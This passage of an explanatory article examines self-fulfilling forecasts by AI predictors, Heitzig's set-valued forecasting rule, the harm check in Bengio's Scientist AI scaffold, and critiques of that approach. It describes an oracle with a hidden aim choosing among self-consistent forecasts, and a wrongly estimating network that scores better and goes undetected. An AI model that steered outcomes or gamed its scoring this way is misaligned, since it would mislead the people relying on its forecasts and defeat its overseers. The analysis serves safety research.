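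To find it, one starts with no answer and adds the consequences step by step. Giving no answer leads to 0.4, so one adds 0.4. Announcing 0.4 leads to about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23, and announcing both 0.4 and 0.31 leads to 0.27, because in this example a wide answer unsettles the founder and moves the outcome back towards 0.4. The process ends with every value from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some separate points up to 0.4. It never reaches 0.8 or 0.9, because it starts below the threshold at 0.8.

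A set with gaps is awkward to report, so one can require an interval. Suppose the probability of success never falls as the announced figure rises, and changes without jumps. Suppose also that announcing a range never leads to a probability outside those its individual values would produce. The interval then runs from the probability without a forecast to the self-consistent value reached by starting there and repeatedly announcing the latest result. For the founder, that is 0.1 to 0.4. Her reaction to wide ranges violates the condition on ranges, but the interval is the same because announcing any part of it leads to a value inside it.

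In the first bankruptcy example, the rule gives 0.1, because the probability of bankruptcy is 0.1 whether the system gives no answer or announces 0.1. In the example where a regulator rescues companies with alarming forecasts, no single figure is correct, but the set containing 0.1 and 0.9 is. A conditional forecast would be more useful than that set because it would also show which figure goes with a rescue.

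### Whether the choice or the influence is the danger

Heitzig thinks an oracle is dangerous because it can choose among self-consistent answers, not because it influences people. He is right that a forecast that changed nobody's mind would be pointless. His rule also solves the problem in the marker example, where every forecast was correct and a hidden aim could determine which one people saw.

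But an answer that nobody chose can still do harm. Under Heitzig's reaction curve, hearing "0.1 to 0.4" lowers the founder's chance of success from 0.4 to about 0.22. A variant of the rule that includes every self-consistent value reports 0.1 to 0.9, and her chance is then about 0.41. Neither rule leaves room for discretion once the designers have adopted it, but her chance depends on which one they adopt, a choice Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. The scaffold of Bengio and colleagues could announce 0.9 if its designers counted the startup's failure as a harm, which makes the designers' values explicit.

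Even if the predictor doesn't choose its answer, the answer still depends on its estimates. Heitzig suggests training a network to estimate $f$ and scoring it on what happens after each report. The network's estimates determine the set, the set affects the outcome, and the outcome determines the score, so the diagram has a path from the estimates to the score through the event. He blocks the learning signal from running back through the choice of set, but selection among networks could still act through that path.

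Suppose a network wrongly estimates that the startup would succeed with probability 0.1 if the founder heard nothing. The rule then reports 0.1, the startup does succeed with that probability after the report, and the expected loss is 0.09. A network with the right estimate reports 0.1 to 0.4, estimates a 0.22 probability of success and has an expected loss of 0.17. The founder always gets an answer, so nobody finds out that the first network's estimate was wrong. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to reports that nobody made as an open question. Randomly withholding answers would test the estimate for silence, but not the estimates for other sets.

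The set-valued rule is therefore more promising as a criterion for the scaffold than as a standalone design, and Heitzig offers it as such a criterion. The predictor would estimate reactions from fixed records, without a score that depends on the outcome. A set can also improve the check on harm. If the estimated risk is a range, the scaffold can release an answer when the whole range is below the threshold, withhold it when the whole range is above, and refer it to a person when the range includes the threshold.

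### Reception

Bengio and colleagues set requirements but give no finished algorithm for sorting text into facts and claims, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that the approach would have the same alignment failures as agents and that the training method falls short for practical and theoretical reasons.

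Introducing an interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be technically solid in practice and fear it will arrive too late, given the rapid progress of the leading systems and the money being spent on them. He adds that the biggest practical objection used to be that customers want agents. Bengio now believes developers can build a capable agent around the predictor without losing the safety guarantees, but the 2026 proof doesn't cover such agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one safeguard among several and recommends partly independent checks alongside it.

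*Latent Coherence* (2026), by other researchers, tests how far current language models already have the consistency this training is meant to produce. It checks whether they obey the law of total probability. The company example breaks this law because the direct forecast is 0.4 and the implied one is 0.355. If a model breaks the law, its forecast depends on how the user splits up the question.
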